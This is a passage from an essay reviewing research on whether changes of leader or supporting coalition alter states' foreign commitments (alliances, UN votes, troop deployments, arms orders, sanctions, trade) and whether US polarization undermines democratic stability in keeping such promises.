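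Studies of bilateral alliances also leave out some well-known cases. New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1984 election and barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. The United States responded in 1986 by suspending its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their alliance with Australia. A coalition change in a democracy seriously damaged an alliance, but ANZUS has three members, so it falls outside a bilateral sample. The treaty also formally stayed in force.

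Leeds and Mattes (2022), two of the original authors, repeated the alliance test in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, which also covers three other areas of foreign policy. They looked at changes of leader between 1918 and 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Their alliance results again supported the argument that new coalitions bring new policies and that democratic institutions weaken the effect. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of the years it covered, but the replication is not independent, because it shares two authors and much of the period with the original study. Leeds and Mattes have posted their data and code on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can check how much the result depends on their choices.

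Evidence from the Iraq war suggests that a change of government can matter more when the commitment is a troop deployment. *Paths towards coalition defection*, a study of the democracies that sent forces to Iraq, found that a change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new government was on the left and no election was coming up. In Spain, for example, the Socialists won the March 2004 election, and within weeks the new prime minister ordered Spanish troops home. Spain remained in NATO, so a count of broken alliances would not include this withdrawal.

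The same study found that the leaders who withdrew troops were often the ones who had sent them. Casualties also played a larger part than earlier research had assumed. For these governments, the burden of the war had grown while their leaders and the groups supporting them stayed the same.

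## Coalition change compared with a mere change of leader

When a new leader relies on the old leader's supporters, other governments can sensibly treat the succession as a formality only if such turnovers disrupt foreign policy less than coalition changes do. Alliances end too rarely to test this well. Votes in the UN General Assembly are better suited because almost every country casts dozens of them each year and can change its position at any time.

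### Votes in the United Nations

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, used 7,049 state-years from 165 countries between 1946 and 2008. They estimated each country's position from its United Nations votes, placing countries that voted alike close together, and measured how far each had moved since the previous year. The measure ignores direction, so a government that moves towards the United States gets the same score as one that moves the same distance away from it.

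The outcome is the logarithm of this movement, so the coefficients can be converted into percentages. In the model with control variables, the coefficient for coalition change is 0.178, and exp(0.178) is about 1.19. A country therefore moved about 19 percent further with a coalition change than when its leader stayed. The coefficient for same-coalition turnover is 0.072, or about 7 percent more movement. If a country would move 10 points on some scale when its leader stayed, it would move about 11.9 with a coalition change and 10.7 with a same-coalition turnover.

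The model also has country fixed effects, so it compares each country only with itself in other years. Without them, unstable countries that change leaders often and have erratic foreign policies could make turnover look disruptive even if new leaders had no influence on how their countries voted. As in the alliance studies, the results could still be misleading if a temporary crisis both brought down a leader and changed foreign policy.

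The coefficient for coalition change is statistically significant and the one for same-coalition turnover is not, but as with the alliance results for democracies and nondemocracies, this does not show that the two effects differ. In the full sample, the difference between the coefficients has a p-value of .189, which means that if both kinds of turnover had the same effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 19 percent of samples. Assuming a two-sided test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a coalition change, compared with a same-coalition turnover, runs from about 5 percent less movement to about 30 percent more.

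The evidence is stronger for nondemocracies. When Mattes and colleagues let the effect differ by regime type, coalition change was associated with about 40 percent more movement in nondemocracies and about 7 percent more in democracies, where the effect was not statistically significant. In nondemocracies, the difference between coalition change and same-coalition turnover has a p-value of .050. This is reasonable evidence that which groups support an autocrat matters more than who the autocrat is, though a slightly different sample or set of controls could easily move the p-value across the conventional threshold.

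These results support the reasoning behind the alliance result, because they suggest that foreign policy depends on the interests a leader represents even when no treaty is involved. They cannot show that new coalitions abandon commitments, because changing a vote does not break a promise.

Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, found that leader turnover makes realignment more likely, especially in nondemocracies with small winning coalitions. Smith also attributes this to interests, since a new autocrat often answers to different supporters. After turnover, countries tended to move back towards a neutral position relative to the United States, which could therefore expect its friends to become somewhat less aligned with it and its opponents somewhat more.

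*International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations* tested whether a dangerous security environment, socialization into international norms or economic dependence reduced the effect of coalition change on UN votes. Such conditions could matter because a small state that depends on a powerful neighbour, for example, has little room to change course. Many of them made voting more consistent in general, but there was only limited evidence that they weakened the effect of a new coalition.

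One finding fits less well. *Country or leader?*, a study of UN votes between 1985 and 2008, found that governments with new rulers gave the United States more support on votes it considered important. It found no robust shift on other votes, which suggests that the new rulers hoped for something in return, such as aid. If their supporters' interests had changed, one would expect a broader shift. The result looks more like a bargain between the United States and a leader with whom it had no history.

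### A fresh start with each leader

McGillivray and Smith (2000) predict such fresh starts in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, arguing that governments often punish a leader rather than a country. For example, as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Bill Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with Yugoslavia's people, only with their leadership's policy. This implied that relations could recover once Slobodan Milošević was gone.

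Their model starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by cheating a partner that cooperates, but both do worse if both cheat. In their example, a successful cheat gets T = 4, mutual cooperation gives each state R = 3, mutual cheating gives each P = 2, and a state that cooperates with a cheat gets 1. In the standard account, states cooperate because one act of cheating would end cooperation for ever. The threat works only if they care enough about the future:

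δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here δ is the value a state places today on one unit of benefit in the next period. With these numbers it must be at least one half. Under this arrangement, a single misunderstanding could end cooperation permanently.

McGillivray and Smith suppose instead that a state refuses to cooperate only with the leader who cheated and starts again with the successor. A leader gains ψ from each period in office, and citizens can remove the leader at a cost of K. If leaders are accountable, cooperation can last as long as two conditions hold:

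δ ≥ (T − R) / (T + ψ − R) and K ≤ (R − P) × δ / (1 − δ)

The condition on δ gives the leader a reason to cooperate. A leader who cheats gains one extra unit now but loses every future period in office. If ψ is 3, δ needs to be only one quarter, so even fairly impatient leaders will cooperate. The condition on K ensures that citizens are willing to remove a leader who cheats. While that leader stays in power, they lose one unit in every later period, and at δ = 0.8 those losses are equivalent to losing 4 units today. They will therefore accept a loss of up to 4 units to replace the leader. Citizens usually lose less than that by holding an election, but they may lose far more by overthrowing a dictator, so disputes with a dictator can last until the dictator dies.

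Jordan is an example of a leader change that mattered without a coalition change. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1990–91 Gulf War because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although there was little sign that Abdullah would change Jordan's policies. Under the CHISOLS rule for monarchies, the coalition had not changed. A government watching only for coalition changes would have missed a large improvement in Jordan's position.

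However, the main change in 1999 was in the Gulf states' policy towards Jordan. The coalition argument is about whether a country with a new leader changes its own policy, so the case is compatible with it. McGillivray and Smith's model is not evidence against the argument either, because it assumes that everyone in a country has the same preferences about cooperation, which means a new leader never represents new interests.

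They also leave open whether foreign governments hold an individual, a cabinet or a whole party responsible, which matters a good deal in democracies. If Britain's partners blamed the Conservative Party for a broken promise, only a change of party would restore their trust, not another Conservative prime minister. The theory would then predict renewed trust at the same times that CHISOLS records coalition changes. The model also assumes that a removed leader never comes back, so it is a poor fit for Donald Trump's return in 2025, when other governments already had four years' experience of him.

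A later article, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005), applies the idea to cases where states choose how deeply to cooperate and cannot observe each other's conduct perfectly. These cases are closer to most real agreements, in which it is often hard to tell cheating from bad luck.

### New leaders and foreign rivals

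A new leader can also affect relations simply because nobody knows how tough he or she is. A foreign rival may provoke a crisis to find out, and the new leader has a reason to respond aggressively to avoid looking weak. Researchers call this the turnover trap because both sides would rather avoid war but act in ways that make it more likely.

*Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu, Licht and Wolford, 2021) examines disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007. If uncertainty about new leaders causes escalation, the risk of escalation should be highest when leaders take office and fall as their rivals learn more about them. Wu, Licht and Wolford found this pattern for two kinds of leader: democratic leaders with no tie to their predecessor's coalition, and autocrats who had inherited their predecessor's coalition.

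Binghamton University's *Turnover test* explains why Amanda Licht and her colleagues expect rivals to test some new leaders more than others. Rivals expect a democratic heir to behave much like the last leader, so they have little to learn from a test. A democratic leader from another party is less predictable and will probably be in office for years, which makes testing worthwhile. An autocrat who has just seized power may be gone within months and is usually busy with enemies at home. An autocratic heir is more secure and, in Licht's view, less bound to serve the predecessor's constituencies than a democratic heir would be. The article's example is Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power in Syria in 2000 with the reputation of a mild, Western-educated doctor.

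For autocracies, this is nearly the reverse of the alliance and UN results, since the dangerous successions are those in which the coalition stays the same. For democracies, a new coalition matters here, although it had no detectable effect on alliances or UN votes. The results probably differ because alliances and votes depend on what a government wants, while escalation also depends on what its rivals believe about it. Israel could infer something about Syria's interests from Assad's reliance on his father's generals, but not much about his resolve.

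### Bringing troops home

The best evidence that a change of leader matters in itself seems at first to come from military operations. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago 2015) covers 143 troop contributions by 62 states to 43 operations, excluding the states that led them. Nineteen contributions ended in defection, which usually meant that the state withdrew early, but in a few cases meant that it changed its troops' mission or turned on an ally. In 33 of the 143 contributions, the state changed leaders at least once while its troops were deployed.

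A change of leader raised the likelihood of defection by about 10 percentage points on average. When the researchers paired each of the 33 cases with a similar one in which the leader had stayed, the estimates rose to between 11 and 28 points. In another model, they estimated the risk separately for democracies and nondemocracies, with and without an election during the deployment.

| Contributing state | Risk of defection if the leader stayed | Risk if the leader changed |
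|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no election | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Democracy, election | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Nondemocracy, no election | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Nondemocracy, election | 2.8% | 6.2% |

The risk roughly doubles in every row, but the exact figures deserve little weight because there are only 19 defections across all the rows. A more serious problem is that the 33 cases mix coalition changes with same-coalition turnovers. Pilster and colleagues explain that they could not separate the two because a democracy withdrew after a coalition change in only two cases: Ireland from Cyprus after the 1973 election, and Italy from Lebanon after a Socialist became prime minister in 1983. Their result therefore shows that turnover matters, but not whether it matters when the coalition stays the same.

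They do give one example where a change of leader within the same coalition seems to have made a difference. Australia had four prime ministers during its deployment in Vietnam, all from the Liberal Party. Robert Menzies and Harold Holt believed in fighting communism far from Australian shores. John Gorton, who took over in 1968, preferred to keep forces at home, and in December 1969 he announced a gradual withdrawal. In South Korea, by contrast, Park Chung-hee stayed in power throughout and kept troops in Vietnam until March 1973.

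Gorton's views may well have mattered, but he waited almost two years to act on them. By then, Richard Nixon had begun to withdraw American troops, and the Australian Labor Party, which opposed the war, had come close to winning the October 1969 election. Holt might have made the same announcement in those circumstances. South Korea also had a financial reason to stay, because the United States was paying for its help.

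*Paths towards coalition defection*, Patrick Mello's study of the Iraq war, shows a smaller difference between new leaders and their predecessors. It covers 51 leaders from 29 democracies, of whom 18 announced an early withdrawal. These 18 included 8 of the 22 leaders who had inherited a deployment (36 percent) and 10 of the 29 who had made the original decision to send troops (34 percent). On these raw figures, the two groups were about equally likely to announce an early withdrawal.

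Applying CHISOLS's party rule to the 22 new leaders shows more of a difference. Of the 13 who came from a different party than their immediate predecessor, six (46 percent) announced an early withdrawal, although in Romania the Supreme Defence Council overruled the prime minister and the troops stayed. Of the nine who came from their predecessor's party or had its backing, two (22 percent) announced an early withdrawal. The gap fits the coalition argument, but with so few leaders it could easily be due to chance.

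The new party's politics seem to have mattered more than the change of party itself. Among the 13 leaders from a different party, four of the five on the left announced an early withdrawal, compared with two of the eight others. The fifth left-wing leader, Miyeegombo Enkhbold of Mongolia, kept his country's troops in Iraq. His party had sent them there in 2003 and had since lost and regained the prime minister's office. His arrival restored the coalition behind the Iraq commitment, much as Trump's return in 2025 restored the one behind the USMCA.

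A coalition change can also unsettle other countries' commitments. Honduras had troops in a Spanish-led brigade and announced their withdrawal two days after the Spanish Socialists won the March 2004 election. The Honduran president who had sent them, Ricardo Maduro, was still in office.

### Arms orders and old enmities

If new leaders make a country less predictable, its arms suppliers should become more cautious, because weapons sold to a friendly country are dangerous if it changes sides. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, tested this with orders for major weapons from 1950 to 2022. Each observation pairs a buyer with a country that had recently supplied it. Myanmar in 2022, for example, is paired with 11 of 188 possible suppliers. Mehrl examined whether the buyer placed at least one order with that supplier in the year after a change of leader.

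He expected orders to fall, especially after coalition changes and in autocracies. A change of leader had no significant effect in any of his four main models. Coalition change had a significant effect only in the most complete model, where it cut the probability of an order by 1.5 percentage points, which he considers negligible. The effect was no larger in autocracies, even those where one person held most of the power. Looking only at a country's biggest suppliers did not change the overall findings.

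Mehrl suggests that suppliers may keep selling to gain influence over the new leader. China, for example, continued to arm Myanmar after the 2021 coup. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had also supplied Myanmar in the five years before the coup, but none appears in the records as a supplier afterwards. Orders may also continue for practical reasons, since a new government inherits aircraft that need parts and pilots who know how to fly them.

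The null result does weaken the idea that a new coalition disturbs foreign policy across the board, but less than it may seem, because an order needs the consent of both buyer and seller. A new government may want to buy elsewhere but stay with its old supplier because that supplier offers better terms to keep it. Mehrl's measure would also miss a government cutting its order from fifty tanks to five.

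Research on rivalries gives conflicting results on coalition change. Bryan Rooney, in *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, used CHISOLS and found that a rivalry is much more likely to end when one of the rivals has a coalition change. Regime change had a separate effect. *A certain gamble*, which covers rivalries between 1919 and 2010, finds no effect from coalition change or from the irregular removal of a leader, for example in a coup. Only reform of a country's institutions made a rivalry more likely to end, whether the country became more democratic, more autocratic or neither.

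*A certain gamble* argues that a conciliatory new leader might be insincere or might soon be replaced, so a rival will risk making peace only after changes that are hard to undo. That is plausible, but it does not explain why Rooney found such a large effect of coalition change even alongside regime change. The studies may differ in which rivalries they include or in when they count one as over. Until someone tests both arguments on the same data, rivalry research supports the coalition claim only weakly, and it does not support the idea that a new leader is enough.

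### How much of the claim survives

A change of leader may matter even when the supporting coalition stays the same. Jordan's neighbours changed course after such a turnover, and rivals seem to test autocratic heirs. The UN study provides the best evidence for distinguishing the two kinds of turnover, but its full sample does not show a reliable difference between their effects.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a nondemocracy's own foreign policy is more likely to change when a new leader has different supporters than when the supporters stay the same. The UN votes support this directly, but only barely, and the alliance result is consistent with it. The claim does not extend to arms orders, and it is little help in predicting how other countries will treat the new leader.

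In democracies, a change of coalition is not enough to predict what will happen to a commitment. In 2004, other governments could learn more from José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero's campaign promise to bring Spain's troops home than from the fact that he led a different party.

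## Why democracies should be steadier, and whether polarization undoes it

Elections regularly bring different groups to power, yet the studies of alliances and UN votes detected no effect of coalition change in democracies. Leeds and Mattes explain this by democratic dampening, the claim that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy weakens the effect of coalition change on foreign policy. They propose two mechanisms: selection makes new leaders less likely to want a different policy, and constraint makes it harder for them to carry one out.

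Either mechanism can be enough to keep a commitment in place. If both main parties want to keep an alliance, it hardly matters whether anyone could stop a president from leaving it, and his own preferences matter much less if the legislature can stop him. Anyone who argues that polarization has made democracies unreliable therefore has to show that both mechanisms have weakened.

Leeds and Mattes also found that democracy dampened the effect of new coalitions on economic sanctions, but not on trade, which changed in democracies too. Mattes points out that trade has clear winners and losers and that people care about it far more than about UN votes. This suggests that democratic institutions offer less protection when the old and new leaders' supporters want different things. However, Leeds and Mattes measured changes in imports, which depend on prices and firms as well as on government policy.

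### How much two coalitions overlap

Mattes estimates that a leader needs about half the vote in a country like the United States and the support of perhaps 5 percent of the population in an oligarchy. She argues that two leaders who each need half the voters will probably share many of them, which gives a new leader little reason to drop a policy that the shared supporters like.

A standard assumption of selectorate theory, in the version taught in the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), is that every member of the selectorate is equally likely to end up in a challenger's winning coalition. If the winning coalition is a share w of the selectorate, each of the old leader's supporters has a probability w of also supporting the new one, so the new coalition keeps, on average, a share w of the old.

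The table applies this to a selectorate of 1,000 people, first with the assumption that supporters come together at random, then without it. It leaves out the one extra vote a candidate needs to win.

| How people choose sides | Old leader's supporters | Also support the new leader | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, w = 0.5 | 500 | 250 on average | 50% |
| At random, w = 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 on average | 5% |
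| Two fixed camps of 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Two fixed camps of 470, and 60 people who always join the winner | 530 | 60 | 11% |

The first two rows show why democracies should be steadier. The third shows the extreme case of the polarization objection, in which voters never switch sides. A change of party then replaces the whole coalition, and a democracy keeps fewer of the old leader's supporters than an oligarchy does. The last row is probably the closest to American elections.

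Overlap is only part of the selection argument. Leaders who need many supporters also have a reason to provide public goods, such as an alliance that protects everyone, because money shared among so many people buys little loyalty.

Suppose the alliance costs 200 units and is worth 1 unit to each citizen. If a leader who needs 500 supporters divided the 200 units among them instead, each would get only 0.4, so she has a reason to keep the alliance, whichever 500 they are. A leader who needs only 50 could give each of them 4 units, and the recipients change with each new coalition. This part of the argument holds even if voters never switch sides, as long as both camps value the alliance.

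The rest of the selection argument concerns the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion. In a two-party contest, whoever wins her vote usually wins the election, so both parties have a reason to move towards her views. In the table's last row, only 60 people in 1,000 change sides, but they decide every election. Their influence disappears only if the parties think they can win more votes by turning out their own supporters than by persuading anyone else.

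Voting rules can also force coalitions to overlap. Any two groups that each contain two thirds of a body must have at least half their members in common, however hostile the parties are. The US Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty, so in an evenly divided chamber at least 17 of the 67 votes must come from the party opposing the president. A treaty therefore starts with some support from the people who may later replace the president who signed it, while a promise that a president makes alone may have none.

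### Who can stop a new leader

When a new leader wants to abandon a commitment, how much a democracy dampens the change depends on its veto players, the actors whose consent is needed to change policy. These may include the legislature, the courts and partners in a coalition government. Officials usually have no formal veto, but they can delay the change.

In one of Mattes's examples, South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The High Court in Pretoria ruled in February 2017 that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government withdrew its notice the following month. The case shows that a court can keep a country in a treaty, but it is not evidence that the effect of a coalition change was dampened, because Jacob Zuma had been president since 2009.

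The Philippines is a better test. Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 and announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China. The alliance survived his presidency, and Mattes attributes this partly to officials who were used to working with the Americans. Duterte gave notice in 2020 that he would end an agreement on visiting American forces, but he reversed that decision in 2021. China's behaviour in the South China Sea gave him a reason to change his mind, so officials probably deserve only some of the credit.

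Mattes's American examples also vary in strength. She mentions the courts' rejection of Donald Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, but the Supreme Court allowed a revised version in 2018. Congress was more effective on Russia, passing a law in 2017 by veto-proof majorities that limited Trump's power to lift sanctions. It also voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO, and in December 2023 it barred any president from leaving the alliance without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

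Veto players can also stop a leader from making a promise that later leaders might abandon. In *The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy*, Friedman (2024) describes how 64 senators sponsored a constitutional amendment in 1953 that would have made international agreements invalid without congressional approval. President Eisenhower responded by declaring that he would not support new UN conventions on economic and social matters, so his successors had no such conventions to abandon.

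### What polarization changes

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, set out an influential version of the polarization objection in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he argued that polarization makes it harder to win bipartisan support for treaties and causes larger policy swings when a new party takes office. These problems make each other worse. A president who cannot get a treaty through the Senate has more reason to make the commitment alone, and a successor from the other party can then break it more easily.

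Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, develops the objection in her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025). She distinguishes polarization over policy from affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. In her view, the two can reinforce each other until winning matters more than following the rules.

Myrick explained the effect on selection in an interview, Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026). Parties have usually kept some areas of foreign policy out of their disputes because each knew it would eventually lose power. When politicians gain more by energizing their own supporters, they have less reason to do this and may even campaign on undoing the other party's agreements. Mattes shares this last worry, because a leader who reverses a policy simply because the other side made it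 may not be serving anyone's interests.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is Myrick's main case. While the Obama administration was still negotiating, the Republican senator Tom Cotton organized an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse the deal. Obama's officials had hoped for some moderate Republican support, but the agreement went ahead without it, and Trump withdrew in 2018. Myrick (2026) asks in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* whether a less divided Congress could have supported some version that would have lasted. Nobody can know, but the agreement had neither bipartisan support nor a treaty's legal protection.

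Polarization also makes it harder for Congress to keep a president in an agreement he wants to leave. Congress usually has to pass a law to stop him, and he can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so 34 loyal senators can sustain it.

James Goldgeier and Elizabeth Saunders argued in a 2018 article that checks on American presidents had been eroding since long before Trump. Friedrichs and Tama (2022), in *Polarization and US foreign policy*, cite that article among research showing that polarization reduces Congress's ability to oversee the executive. Polarization also makes it harder to assemble the broad majorities needed to pass laws, which gives presidents more freedom to act alone.

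Voters may not provide much of a check either. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a foreign crisis. She told half of them that Kamala Harris was president and the other half that Donald Trump was, then described how the president responded. People tended to approve of the response when the president came from their own party and disapprove of the same response when the president came from the other. The experiment covered only crises with adversaries, so it does not directly show that voters would forgive a broken promise to an ally.

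In *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023), Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Gene Park report four experiments on American voters' willingness to defend South Korea. They conclude that polarization could make it harder for the United States to keep its alliance promises.

### The case that the parties still agree

Friedman thinks most of this literature gets the trend wrong. He examined opinion surveys, congressional votes and party platforms, and found that most Democrats and Republicans still support the principles that both parties shared under Truman and Eisenhower: military superiority, the defence of allies, open trade and work through international institutions. In his view, foreign policy became more divisive because later presidents took on new aims that the parties had never agreed on, such as spreading democracy and limiting climate change.

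Other evidence partly supports him. Friedrichs and Tama report that members of Congress from both parties still vote together surprisingly often on foreign policy. They also cite surveys in which both parties' voters supported alliances, overseas bases and trade, though they disagreed more about international institutions and which threats mattered most. Myrick herself says that foreign policy is less polarized in the United States than in many comparable countries, and names South Korea, Taiwan and Israel as democracies where foreign policy is more central to party politics.

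Friedman's argument defends the selection mechanism but somewhat weakens the case for the constraint mechanism. Writing before the 2024 election, he accepted that Trump might renounce NATO or raise tariffs sharply if he won, but attributed this to Trump's own beliefs rather than to a division between the parties. If he is right, a change of coalition does not explain what followed. But it also means that a president can depart from what most voters in both parties want, leaving allies to rely on other institutions to stop him.

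### How people abroad judge a divided partner

Polarization could damage cooperation even if no American president broke another agreement, because other countries might expect one to. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) tested this on about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, another read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a control group read neither. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

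Reading about policy disagreement lowered support for future agreements with the United States by 0.18 points and belief in its reliability as a future partner by 0.22 points. These readers were about 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect. In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, an earlier account of the project, Myrick describes a second experiment on 150 British members of parliament and draws the same overall conclusion.

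Myrick also concludes that polarization did not make the British doubt existing commitments, but her data support this less firmly. Reading about policy disagreement lowered the belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid by 0.13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.04. That range includes the effects she found on future cooperation, so the experiment cannot show that people judge old promises differently from new ones.

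Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, ran a larger experiment in August 2024 with about 6,000 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States. They asked respondents to imagine the United States in 2028 and randomly varied the political features they described. The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. The last column covers American respondents, who judged their own country's guarantees to allies.

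| Feature of the imagined United States | Favourable view of its government | Belief that its promise of nuclear protection is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Divided government | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic majority in Congress | +4.1 | No detectable effect |
| Democratic president | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

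Polarization mattered more than which party held the presidency, so a change of party might not restore trust. A smaller repeat in the United States and Britain in June 2025 gave similar results. But the effects on views of the promise of protection are much smaller than those on people's general opinion of the government. They are probably also less certain than they look, because Webley-Brown and Sukin clustered their standard errors by country, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are only five clusters.

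The result for divided government fits poorly with the dampening argument. When different parties control the presidency and Congress, a president faces more obstacles to abandoning a commitment, yet respondents trusted the United States less. Many worried that a divided government would be slow to act in a crisis. Obstacles to change help an ally worried about the next election, but an ally under attack needs a quick decision.

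### Does the United States still meet the conditions?

Leeds and Mattes recognized that their pattern might not last. Mattes said in 2023 that severe polarization could leave no median voters to pull leaders towards moderate policies. She also worried about democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually weaken democratic institutions, because it can exclude voters and weaken the actors who constrain a leader. In the random-draw example, a leader who needs the support of a third of the selectorate instead of half would keep a third of the old coalition on average.

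Direct evidence on backsliding and broken commitments is scarce. In *Democratic Backsliding and Foreign Policy*, Appel and Croco (2024) used records of international events from 2005 to 2018 and found that backsliding states were more likely than full democracies to act aggressively towards other countries. Their result fits the idea that weaker institutions leave leaders freer to act abroad, but a government can threaten its rivals and still keep its promises to its allies.

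Measures of democracy give some reason to doubt that the United States is still one of the steady democracies. Polity, a widely used scale from −10 to 10, rated the country 5 for 2020, just below its threshold for a democracy, and 8 for 2021. In Bright Line Watch's surveys of American political scientists, the average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. These ratings combine many things, including voting rights and press freedom, and do not show whether the parties still compete for the same voters or whether Congress could stop a withdrawal from a treaty.

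The evidence on selection since 2025 is mixed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The American Political Environment Is Ripe for a New Foreign Policy Vision* argues that Trump has not persuaded most Republican voters to support central parts of his "America First" agenda, apart from immigration. In its polling, 74 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of independents wanted the United States to consult its major allies before making major decisions, more than in 2020. A future president could therefore win voters by honouring alliances. But the Constitution bars Trump from another term, so he has less reason than most leaders to care what the median voter wants.

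Voters also seem willing to follow their own president. Myrick notes that about three quarters of Republicans approved of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, while a similar share of Democrats disapproved. A large majority of Republicans also supported the war with Iran that year, although Trump had campaigned against such interventions. If party loyalty can change what supporters accept this quickly, their earlier opinions don't reliably predict what a president can do.

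Myrick also sees the Iran war as evidence that constraints on presidents are weak, since Trump entered it without real resistance from Congress. But presidents of both parties used force without congressional approval long before polarization was this high, so the war is weaker evidence about whether treaties will survive than it might seem. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University argues more broadly that weak checks, combined with presidents from opposite ends of politics, could make policy swing so widely that only the credulous would trust American commitments.

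The 2015 Paris climate agreement has already followed this pattern. Obama joined it without asking the Senate for a vote, Trump left, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025. Friedman sees this as a dispute over a new aim that the parties never shared. When a foreign government is deciding whether to rely on an American promise, that explanation matters less than whether both parties want to keep the promise and whether a president can withdraw from it unilaterally.

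Tariffs are harder for Friedman to explain this way, because open trade was part of the old consensus. Trump raised them sharply in 2025, mostly without new legislation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had used for many of them did not authorize tariffs. He announced new ones under a different law the same day, but that law limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

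## Which kinds of commitment are most exposed

In his first term, Donald Trump kept the United States in NATO, took it out of the Paris climate agreement and started a trade war with China. The same change of supporting coalition preceded all three decisions, so it cannot explain why they differed. Some commitments may be easier or more tempting for a new leader to drop. Leeds and Mattes compared military alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade, which differ in ways that could affect this.

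Mattes describes three of these differences. Some issues divide society more than others, and people care about them more. Leaders can decide some matters alone but need a legislature for others. International law binds states more tightly in some areas than in others. The table applies these differences to the four policies. Mattes contrasts only trade and UN votes on the first difference, so the table's entries there for alliances and sanctions are rough guesses.

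| Policy | Divides society | Leader's control | Force of international law | Effect of coalition change in democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Probably somewhat | Often needs the legislature | Usually binding | Weaker than in nondemocracies |
| UN votes | Little | Almost complete | None | Weaker than in nondemocracies |
| Sanctions | Probably somewhat | Sometimes needs the legislature | Binding only in some cases, such as UN sanctions | Weaker than in nondemocracies |
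| Trade | A great deal | Varies | Binding where an agreement covers it | Present in democracies too |

Four policies are too few to separate the effects of three dimensions, but UN votes provide some evidence. After an election, democracies changed their trade more readily than their UN votes, even though trade faces legal obstacles and neither legislatures nor international law stops a new leader from changing UN votes. This suggests that disagreement at home matters more than the obstacles do. Another possible explanation is that new leaders have little to gain from changing UN votes.

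### Sanctions and the American exception

Leeds and Mattes studied when states ended sanctions they had threatened or imposed. Coalition changes made little difference when the data included the United States, but when they excluded it, new coalitions were more likely to bring a change of policy. Mattes attributes this difference to the United States being a very stable sanctioner.

A country that supplies many of the cases can hide an effect in this way. Suppose that 60 of every 100 sanctions are American and have a 10 percent chance of ending each year, whether or not the coalition has changed, and that a coalition change raises the chance from 10 to 15 percent for the other 40. The overall average after a coalition change would be 12 percent. A real difference of 5 percentage points would shrink to 2, which a researcher could easily mistake for random variation.

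Leaving out the United States is therefore reasonable for a study of how countries behave in general. But the American cases are more useful to a foreign government trying to predict what the next American president will do, and in those cases a new coalition seems to have made little difference.

American law may be part of the reason. Congress wrote the embargo on Cuba into law in 1996, so later presidents could loosen or tighten it but not abolish it. Barack Obama eased restrictions on travel and banking, and Trump reimposed some of them, but the embargo stayed in place through both changes of party.

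The end of a sanction is also harder to interpret than the end of an alliance. A government may lift sanctions because its new supporters dislike them or because the target has given in. In the second case, the sanctions have worked and the government has not gone back on its threat.

In a 2004 article on how long sanctions last, Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam found that changes of leader affected the duration of sanctions in nondemocracies but not in democracies. They did not separate leader changes that brought in a new coalition from those that kept the same one. Their result is equally consistent with the coalition argument and with McGillivray and Smith's theory that governments punish leaders rather than countries.

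### Why trade is different

Trade is the exception among the four policies, because imports shifted after coalition changes in democracies too. A large coalition may not keep trade policy stable. Suppose a tariff on foreign steel costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings each of 200,000 steelworkers $4,000. The households lose $1 billion and the workers gain $800 million, so the country is worse off. But $10 is too little to change anyone's vote, while $4,000 may well decide how a steelworker votes. A party that needs the steel towns will defend the tariff, while one that relies on grain exporters may want to remove it, because other countries could retaliate against their crops.

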